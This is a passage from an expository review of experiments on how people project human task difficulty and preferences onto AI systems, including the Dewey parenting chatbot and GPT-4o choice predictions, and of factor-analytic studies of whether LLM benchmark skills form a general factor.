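Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Prolific participants in August 2024, using the success rates in the example. They divided mathematics problems into a blue set, which people found easy, and a green set, which people found hard. Each participant assigned 30 problems from each set, one at a time, to either a random person or the AI. After each decision, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded, and they earned three cents if it had. At the end they made one larger decision, choosing people or AI for ten more problems of each colour.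 The best choice was AI for green and people for blue.

Dreyfuss and Raux varied how they presented the AI. Half the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. The other participants read about a "black box", described in the passive voice and with no reference to anything human. The researchers expected people to project less onto the black box and therefore make fewer all-or-nothing choices.

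In the Morgan group, 34% of the 59 participants chose AI for both colours, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

These groups formed a second, smaller sample. In the first sample, which had groups of 150 and 159 participants, the black box also reduced the share who chose AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Many participants in that sample had misjudged which set people found harder. In the second sample, the researchers told participants that the blue problems were grade-school level and the green ones high-school level. The evidence that a less humanlike presentation reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to good decisions.

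It is less clear that the black box worked by reducing projection. The explanation is supported by a difference after 60 decisions: Morgan participants who expected more of the AI on easy problems still tended to expect more of it on hard ones, while the black-box group showed no clear link, as if they had stopped assuming a single ability. But the average expectations fit the explanation less well. Before seeing any results, the Morgan group expected the AI to succeed at 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones, while the black-box group expected 75% and 63%. The black box lowered expectations overall but did not shrink the gap between easy and hard. Lower trust alone would make people less inclined to use AI for everything, but the difference between the groups remained after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for initial expectations.

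Participants also learned more than the mathematical model allows. By the end, the Morgan group estimated the AI's success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones (the true rate was 66% for both). On average, they had noticed that the AI did no worse on problems that people find hard. They estimated human success on the easy problems at 72%, when the true rate was 78%, so many of them must have thought people and AI were about equally good at those problems. Some of the overuse may have come from that impression rather than from a lasting belief that AI finds hard what people find hard.

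### A parenting chatbot

Besides projecting human difficulty onto AI, people could also assume that a machine confuses the same things that people confuse. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey has a store of questions and answers that staff have checked. When a user asks something, it finds the stored question with the most similar text and displays that question's answer. Its mistakes are therefore usually sound answers to a question the user didn't ask.

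Some of these mistakes look much stranger than others. One user asked which car seat was best and got advice on where in the car to install one. Another asked the same question in slightly different words and got advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person might give the first after mishearing the question. If a person gave the second, we would wonder whether they had been listening at all. Dewey gave the baby-food answer because its measure of similarity differs from ours, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stranger mistake is therefore no better evidence of its overall quality than the more understandable one.

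They searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. This left five pairs in which both answers were about equally useless but one was clearly stranger. The researchers then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. Each participant read three conversations in which Dewey gave a useful answer, followed by two in which it did not. The two failures were the more understandable ones for 451 participants and the stranger ones for 454.

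Both groups lost confidence in Dewey after the failures, but the group that saw the stranger failures lost 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey something. That is about 15 people and 6 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

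Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so here projection led people to turn away from a good system. The comparison between the failures was slightly uneven, because in all five pairs parents rated the more understandable answer as slightly more useful on average. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis. Even the "understandable" failures were odd by human standards, since parents typically gave a reasonable person no more than about a 25% chance of making any of them. The experiment therefore compared strange mistakes with very strange ones, and mistakes that people often make might have reduced trust in Dewey even less.

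Based on this, Raux suggested in his interview with Zaino that developers who train a chatbot on human ratings of its answers could give more weight to mistakes that would do more damage to users' trust.

### An experiment that found little effect on bids

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find a similar reaction to mistakes on easy tasks but mostly did not. They cited Dreyfuss and Raux (in the proceedings of the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation) and an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues, which found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. However, Anthis, Cha and colleagues used a different task and a different measure from those studies.

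The participants, 577 adults in the United States, watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

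Participants who had seen more errors bid less, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Before and after the experiment, participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). This evidence is weak because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The statements also concern AI in general rather than the diagram tool.

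The results conflict less than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of about five cents in bids. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, that corresponds to ten percentage points in the tool's chance of success. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations of ChatGPT by only about five points more than a failure on a hard one. The diagram study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

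The design of the diagram study also gives a reason to expect no effect. Every participant saw the same ten tasks, so those who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams also saw it succeed at complex ones. Under the ability model, the easy failures should lower expectations and the hard successes should raise them. With the formula that Item Response Theory commonly uses, these effects cancel exactly. Only the number of successes matters, so failing an easy task and passing a hard one leads to the same estimate of ability as the reverse. Participants who projected completely could therefore have bid the same on average in both groups. In the mathematics experiment, each participant saw only one result before the second prediction, so no other result could cancel its effect.

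Anthis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people may not mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is easy to recognise. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and readily rely on it. The pattern in the diagram study was easy to spot because all the errors fell at one end of the scale. To test this explanation, they propose an experiment in which some participants see errors that are harder to predict, such as those that depend on unusual characters in a label. Participants who had spotted the pattern could also have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would not show up in the average bid.

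Familiarity with AI may also matter. Anthis and colleagues found that, among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. This result came from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it, but it fits the idea that people rely on what humans find hard when they know little else about AI. Only 24% of the participants who judged ChatGPT in late 2023 said they had ever interacted with AI. If projection fades with experience, the same experiment might find less of it now.

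### When projection misleads

ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, and its results on these problems are little help in judging what is hard for current systems. The experiment still shows something about people, who used human difficulty to predict the system's results even though the two were unrelated. How far this habit misleads people depends on the system.

Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the problems to two other systems of the time, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Bard's success rate fell on average by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, almost exactly the slope participants had expected of ChatGPT. But human difficulty accounted for only about 2% of the variation in Bard's results, so it was a poor guide to which problems Bard would fail. GPT-4 got nearly all the problems right, so participants' expectations of ChatGPT would have been too low for GPT-4 at every level of difficulty,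 especially on the hardest problems.

For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. Most users do not know how a system works or what it was trained on, so what people find difficult is a natural place to start. Someone who made no assumptions would avoid the mistakes that come from projection, but they would have to learn about each kind of task separately, which might take so long that they lost much of the system's benefit.

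Projection also differs from the general overestimate that Brooks describes. The participants who judged ChatGPT gave it an average chance of 80% of solving a problem, and it solved 82%, so their overall estimate was almost exactly right. But they misjudged which problems it would fail, trusting it too much with fourth-grade arithmetic and too little with high-school mathematics.

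## Experiments on how people carry a judgement of AI from one task to another

In the experiments with school mathematics, people learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem and predicted how it would do on another of the same kind. Brooks worries about inferences between less similar tasks, such as from captioning a photograph to knowing whether a baby can play Frisbee. To measure how far people generalize, an experimenter has to show them a result in one subject and ask what they expect in another.

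Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Of these tasks, 57 come from MMLU, which tests knowledge of subjects including mathematics, literature, law and business. The other 22 come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks designed to be difficult for LLMs.

Participants on Prolific read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer it correctly. They then saw how the LLM had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples in all.

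### When one answer changes expectations of another

In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, seeing the LLM's answer to one question usually didn't change participants' estimates for the other. This limits Brooks's claim about people, since they don't treat every success as a sign of general intelligence. They seem to need some connection between two questions before they carry a judgement from one to the other.

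Someone who already assumed that an LLM could answer almost anything would have no reason to revise their estimate after one more correct answer, so an unchanged estimate is not always a sign of caution. The survey measured how beliefs changed, so it is better evidence of what people infer from a single result than of how much ability they assumed at the start.

Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages because most random pairs would have told them little. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. The full collection therefore contains far more changes of mind than a random sample would.

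BERT became fairly good at predicting these changes in belief. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, it rated the first as more likely to cause a change 81% of the time. The figure was 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the LLM's answer had been correct, and 69% when the rule also used whether both questions came from the same task. People's inferences therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

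Some of these patterns fit the ability model. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. One participant gave this kind of reason, writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another relied instead on an idea about machines, writing, "This question is just math, it should know".

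Participants also generalized more from failures than from successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of a change of belief of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on data with many changes of belief, but the participants' responses showed the same difference. If wrong answers usually lower expectations, people may lose trust in an LLM on other tasks more readily after seeing it fail than they gain trust after seeing it succeed.

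### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues call the rule that people follow in making these inferences the human generalisation function. They write it as

b(x | x', f)

which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given that the person has seen its answer to question x'. The belief before seeing that answer is b(x | f), and the survey measured the difference between the two.

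These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give a model to do. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but a person who thinks a model is good at summarising meetings and bad at answering emails will only give it the meetings. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance, which is the share of correct answers a model gives on the questions that people choose to give it:

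human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The sum is over all questions x, where h(x | f) is the share of the person's use of model f that goes to question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. A model can score badly on this measure because it answers few questions correctly, or because people tend to use it for questions it gets wrong.

They illustrate this with two models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. On a benchmark with equal numbers of questions from the three areas, A would score 33% and B 67%. Now suppose that people try both models and correctly conclude that A is good only for arithmetic. They use it only for that, and it scores 100%. They see B do arithmetic and the harder kind of calculus, conclude that it can do mathematics,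 and use it equally for all three. B then scores

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 67%

even though it can answer every question that A can, and more.

B may be the better model to have. With one question from each area, B's user gets two correct answers and one wrong one, while A's user gets one correct answer and has to do the calculus some other way. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth -c, B is worth 2 - c and A is worth 1, so people are better off with A only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

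Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one can do everything the other can. The only conditions are that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. But the proof relies on hypothetical users who ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. It doesn't show how often real users come close to doing this.

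### When mistakes are costly

To see whether anything similar happened with real models, Vafa and colleagues tested eight LLMs and compared their answers with the beliefs people would have formed about them. They scored each belief by

y × b + α × (1 - y) × (1 - b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's belief that it will. The first part rewards confidence in correct answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user for whom α is 1 would use the model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, and a user for whom α is 99 would want to be 99% sure.

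The scores for three of the models show how the order changed:

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models when mistakes carried little weight, and the lowest when they carried the most. The researchers attribute this to false confidence. A larger model gets more questions right, so people see more successes and raise their expectations, even for questions it will get wrong. When α is 99, almost the whole score comes from those questions, and the score falls when people expect the model to get them right.

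The difference is very small, however. With α at 99, the score is close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. So GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would give it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and gave no margin of error. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, because participants had not judged each of the eight models.

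The score also does not account for how many mistakes a model makes, because the researchers divided it by the highest total the model could have reached. If one model got 20 questions in 100 wrong and another got 60 wrong, and people trusted 62% of the first model's wrong answers and 61% of the second's, they would accept about 12 wrong answers from the first model and about 37 from the second. So the finding that people would be slightly more overconfident about GPT-4's failures does not imply that using GPT-4 would harm them more.

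In one case from the survey, participants saw an LLM correctly answer that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. They became more confident that it could tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, the one who stuck a knife in someone's heart or the one who took away his son's games for skipping school. Llama-2 answered the Hume question correctly but got the other one wrong. In another case, it kept track of three players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem. These inferences misled people in just the way Brooks describes. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often people are misled.

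Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment to check whether the same inferences work better when applied to people. They used only high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and told participants that the answers came from either humans or AI systems without saying which, so participants had no reason to judge the two differently. Both their confident predictions of a right answer and their predictions of a wrong one were correct more often when the answer came from a human. The evidence is limited, with only 585 pairs and two kinds of question, but it supports Brooks's view that the same habit of inference can work well for people and less well for machines.

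### From grammar to travel plans

People may see many of a chatbot's answers on one kind of work before they use it for another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what judgements of it they carry over.

The participants, 240 adults in the United States recruited on Prolific, worked with an AI assistant on three tasks in random order: finding errors in sentences, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round the participant either answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds.

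Participants who rated the AI more highly at the end of one task also expected more of it at the start of the next. On average, participants whose final estimates were 10 points higher gave starting estimates 3 to 4 points higher on the next task, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues concluded that people carry their impressions of the AI from one task to the next.

But this link may arise because some people are more optimistic about AI than others, and would give higher estimates for every task whatever they had seen. Participants did differ widely in this way, with each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation going with a starting estimate about 8 points higher. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the link fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was not statistically significant. That figure may be too low. Each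 participant changed tasks only twice, and anyone who started the second task with high expectations would also tend to finish it with high expectations, which makes a further rise at the start of the third task harder to detect.

The random order of the tasks gives a cleaner test, because chance decided how accurate an AI each participant had just worked with. When the AI had been 10 points more accurate on the previous task, participants' starting estimate for the next task was about 0.9 points higher. The AI was 60 points more accurate on the picture task than on the grammar task, so coming from the picture task instead would raise the next starting estimate by about 5 points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from that of the task, because the AI was always bad at grammar and always good with pictures. Carry-over probably exists, but this experiment suggests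 that it is modest.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with one assistant and could not tell whether its skills were linked, so some carry-over was reasonable.

A mistaken starting estimate could matter for some time, because participants were slow to correct it. Before each task, they had said how one correct or one wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used these predictions to calculate how far each later answer should have moved the estimate under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule implied. They also handed more decisions to the AI when they thought it more accurate.

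The study used controlled simulations, and no participant used a real LLM. The researchers scripted the AI's answers in advance to fix its accuracy, which they could not have done with a real model because its answers vary with the wording of a request. They also told participants the truth after every round. This let them measure how people learn from clear evidence, but users of a real chatbot often can't tell whether an answer is right, so they might rely on their general impression of it for longer. Chatbot users can also reword a request, edit an answer or use only part of it, while participants had to choose between the AI's answer and their own.

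### Lessons that spread too far

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports a partly counterproductive attempt to prevent mistaken carry-over by teaching people where an LLM fails. One lesson was that the LLM tended to succeed on questions related to sociology. Before the teaching, participants predicted that it would fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterwards they predicted only 3 failures, apparently because they took the moral questions to be a kind of sociology and wrongly applied the lesson to them.

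These participants had also learned that the LLM was likely to fail on questions involving calculation. The number of questions they expected it to answer correctly fell from 16 to 10 in high-school statistics and from 7 to 2 in machine learning, but did not change in high-school computer science. People thus also generalise from a warning about one kind of question, and have to guess which questions it covers.

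*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) reports an experiment from before the spread of LLMs. In it, 400 people worked with a robot on a search task, then decided whether to hand it control for mapping and for firefighting. Mapping needed abilities similar to those for searching but might involve different aims, while firefighting called for a similar attitude to risk but different abilities. The results suggest that people carried over what they had learned about the robot's abilities separately from what they had learned about its intentions, and that their stated trust in it was not enough to predict their decisions.

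### What people expect an AI to choose

Intentions matter when a decision has no correct answer, such as how much money to risk or give away. The right choice depends on what a person wants, so an AI acting for someone has to choose as that person would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict what an AI will choose in such decisions.

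In January 2025, 300 US adults, again from Prolific, made choices in nine problems involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when asked to decide on a user's behalf. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but participants did not know this.

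Four of the problems show the pattern:

| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect | 57% | 51% | 10% |
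| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (the prediction matches the human average) to 1 (it matches GPT-4o's). For the gift to a stranger, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, which gives 4.4/(4.4 + 17.3), or about 0.20. That was the highest of the nine values, and the lowest was 0.08.

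Participants also expected the AI to choose as they did. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. Those who had been generous in the other gift problems also predicted a more generous AI for a gift of up to 200 tokens, a problem in which participants had made no choice of their own. This suggests that they were not just repeating remembered answers.

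In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier ones had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they predicted an average gift of 24 tokens when the true average was 20. Predicting from one's own choices works reasonably well for other people, so the predictions about GPT-4o were inaccurate mainly because its choices differed so much from human ones.

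When the researchers gave the same problems to three other LLMs, most predictions were still closer to human choices, but a few were closer to the AI's. People predicted the two smaller models more accurately than the larger ones. The researchers had also prompted GPT-4o to choose without first writing out any reasoning, and it might have chosen differently otherwise. The size of the errors will depend on the model, but He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences. Participants with different preferences made different predictions about the same AI, and at most one of those predictions could be exactly right.

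He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such mistakes could lead people to hand over too many decisions. In the model, improving the AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a person can decide without looking into the details and expect a loss of 1. The AI's choices miss what the person wants by 2.1, and the loss is the square of the miss. The person expects the AI to miss by only half as much, so they expect a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and make the decision themselves. An improved AI misses by 1.9. The person now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and hands the decision over unless they expect a smaller loss from looking into the details themselves. If they hand it over, their real loss is 1.9², or 3.61. The experiment did not test this, because participants made predictions but never chose whether to delegate.

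This mistake concerns what an AI will choose, while the one Brooks describes concerns what an AI can do. It may also have the opposite effect on fear, because people who assume that an AI's choices will be much like their own have less reason to worry about an AI that chooses differently.

### Lay participants and AI specialists

Vafa and colleagues, Biswas and colleagues, and He and colleagues all recruited participants from Prolific's general pool and asked them about particular questions or decisions. Arguments about existential risk concern systems that may not exist yet, over years or decades, and the people who make them cannot check a prediction after each round. Some of these people also know far more about AI than a typical participant. No published experiment seems to have tested AI specialists in a similar way.

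The nearest comparison is between people who use AI more and people who use it less. In the study by He and colleagues, neither using generative AI at least two days a week nor paying for a subscription was associated with more accurate predictions of GPT-4o's choices. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants who rated their own understanding of AI more highly began with higher estimates of its accuracy. But using a chatbot, even every day, is different from training one or testing it systematically.

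*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that professional researchers may make the same inference when they use LLMs to simulate human participants. They may expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one in a text, as a person who understood the concept would, but models often pass one such test and fail the other. The paper cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared LLMs' predictions with people's on new scenarios. The review shows that researchers often leave the inference unchecked, but it does not show how often they get it wrong.

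Specialists might do better, because they are more likely to know what a system was trained on and how its performance changes from task to task. But they could also become overconfident from seeing a system succeed every day, or too sceptical from spending their time on its failures. An experimenter could test this by giving specialists the same pairs of questions that Vafa and colleagues gave to the public.

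## Measurements of whether AI skills come together

Judging an AI system as one would judge a person leads to mistakes only if the system's skills follow a different pattern from a person's. Since 2023, researchers have applied psychologists' methods for studying people to LLMs, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is close to 1 if the models that do better on one also do better on the other, and close to 0 if scores on one don't help predict scores on the other. When all the correlations are high, a single weighted average of a model's scores preserves most of the information about how the models differ. Principal component analysis finds the weighted average that preserves the most. Researchers call this average the first component,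 and the share of the information it preserves the "variance explained". Factor analysis is a similar method that treats the correlations as the effect of one or more hidden dimensions and allows for variation specific to each test.

If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains

share of variance = (1 + (k - 1) × r)/k

If every pair of ten benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 10% if the ten benchmarks were unrelated, but 25% if there were only four, so a high percentage is less impressive when there are few tests.

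### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), was the first study of this kind on LLMs, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). It covered 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance, described the scores better than one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text).

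A model could be strong on one factor and unremarkable on another. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, for example, were the best at predicting text but mediocre at reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. Burnell and colleagues warned that their sample was small, and their statistical model fitted the data poorly. However, a second method, better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks.

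Larger samples pointed to one dominant dimension. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component was an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. Adding two more components, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

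Ruan and colleagues also used such scores to make predictions. They fitted a formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a model to act over many steps, based on its results on simpler benchmarks. This inference from observed performance to wider competence relied on how the two kinds of task go together in other LLMs, whereas the people in Brooks's examples rely on what they know about humans.

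The largest of the early studies was *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

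Stronger correlations between test scores don't make LLMs more general than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. For example, none measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU. Tests with hundreds of questions also give steadier scores than a person can produce in one sitting, and steadier scores correlate more strongly. These reasons may not explain the whole difference, since even the purely verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or learned achievement.

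### Is the general factor weakening?

The pattern also appears in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 LLMs' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*) examined whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later ones. Krakauer connects the decline with the arrival of models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning.

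If he is right, AI skills are becoming less correlated. But he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. The scores of four models can differ along at most three dimensions, and the first would often account for more than half the variance even if the scores were random.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component. The correlations that remained were mostly negative, averaging -0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. Much of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the general component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on one test must be below it on another, and this alone produces an average correlation of about -0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated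 positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a curve to each benchmark, which we can write as

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(-s × (C - D)))

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the ability model with one extra term, s. The difficulties come from how other AI systems did on the benchmarks, however, and not from how people did. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

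One number can summarise many benchmarks because they mostly rank models in the same order. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model that outranks others in mathematics will probably outrank them in coding too.

Still, a single score doesn't capture all the differences between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance, less than in the studies with fewer and more similar tests. Models that scored high on a weaker second component tended to do well on tasks that involve operating a computer and poorly on images and advanced mathematics. The author named this component "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised Anthropic's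 Claude from the benchmarks that counted most in it. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what people generally believed about Anthropic's priorities.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern using separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. In most generations, Claude models did better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, because the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

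### High correlations with a lopsided profile

Even a perfect general factor would not mean that AI systems have the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Consider five invented models that take a test of mathematics and a test of planning:

| Model | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 55 |
| E | 95 | 70 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.999, and one component explains 99.9% of the variance. Yet every model scores lower on planning than on mathematics, and the gap grows from 10 points for model A to 25 for model E.

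Suppose people usually score about the same on both tests. Someone who judges model E as they would a person will see its 95 in mathematics and expect about 95 in planning, which is 25 points too high. Someone who has tested the four weaker models will have seen planning scores rise by three points for every four points in mathematics, and will predict about 66 for E, close to the true score of 70. Both infer a wider ability from one result, but the first goes wrong by assuming that E's scores follow the human pattern.

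Correlations cannot show the gap because they do not depend on the average score on each test. If the examiner took ten points off every planning score, the correlation would stay the same. For the same reason, a Claude model whose mathematics index equals its general index is as good at mathematics as one would expect of an LLM at its level, but its mathematics could still be far ahead of its other skills by human standards.

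A task that every model fails drops out of the analysis, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. A study could therefore find a very strong general factor even if every model in it lacked some ability that nearly all people have.

### Why a good model might be good at everything

Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a sample that spans several years, the later models are better than the early ones at almost everything, and this alone produces high correlations. One test in Epoch AI's comparison, for example, has results for models from 2019 to 2025. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and measured how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so time doesn't account for most of the general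 factor.

Models released on the same day can also differ greatly in size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Size and computing power could explain the general factor by giving models more general ability, in which case the factor would still reflect a real ability.

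Shared training data also makes it less clear what the factor means. As Krakauer notes, LLM developers all use overlapping collections of internet text. A model that absorbs more of this text may improve at law, medicine and history together without getting better at working out anything new. Ilić and Gignac's correlations are consistent with this. Their three groups of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, while two of their small sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. But the shortest tests gave less reliable scores, which would have lowered some of the correlations in mathematics.

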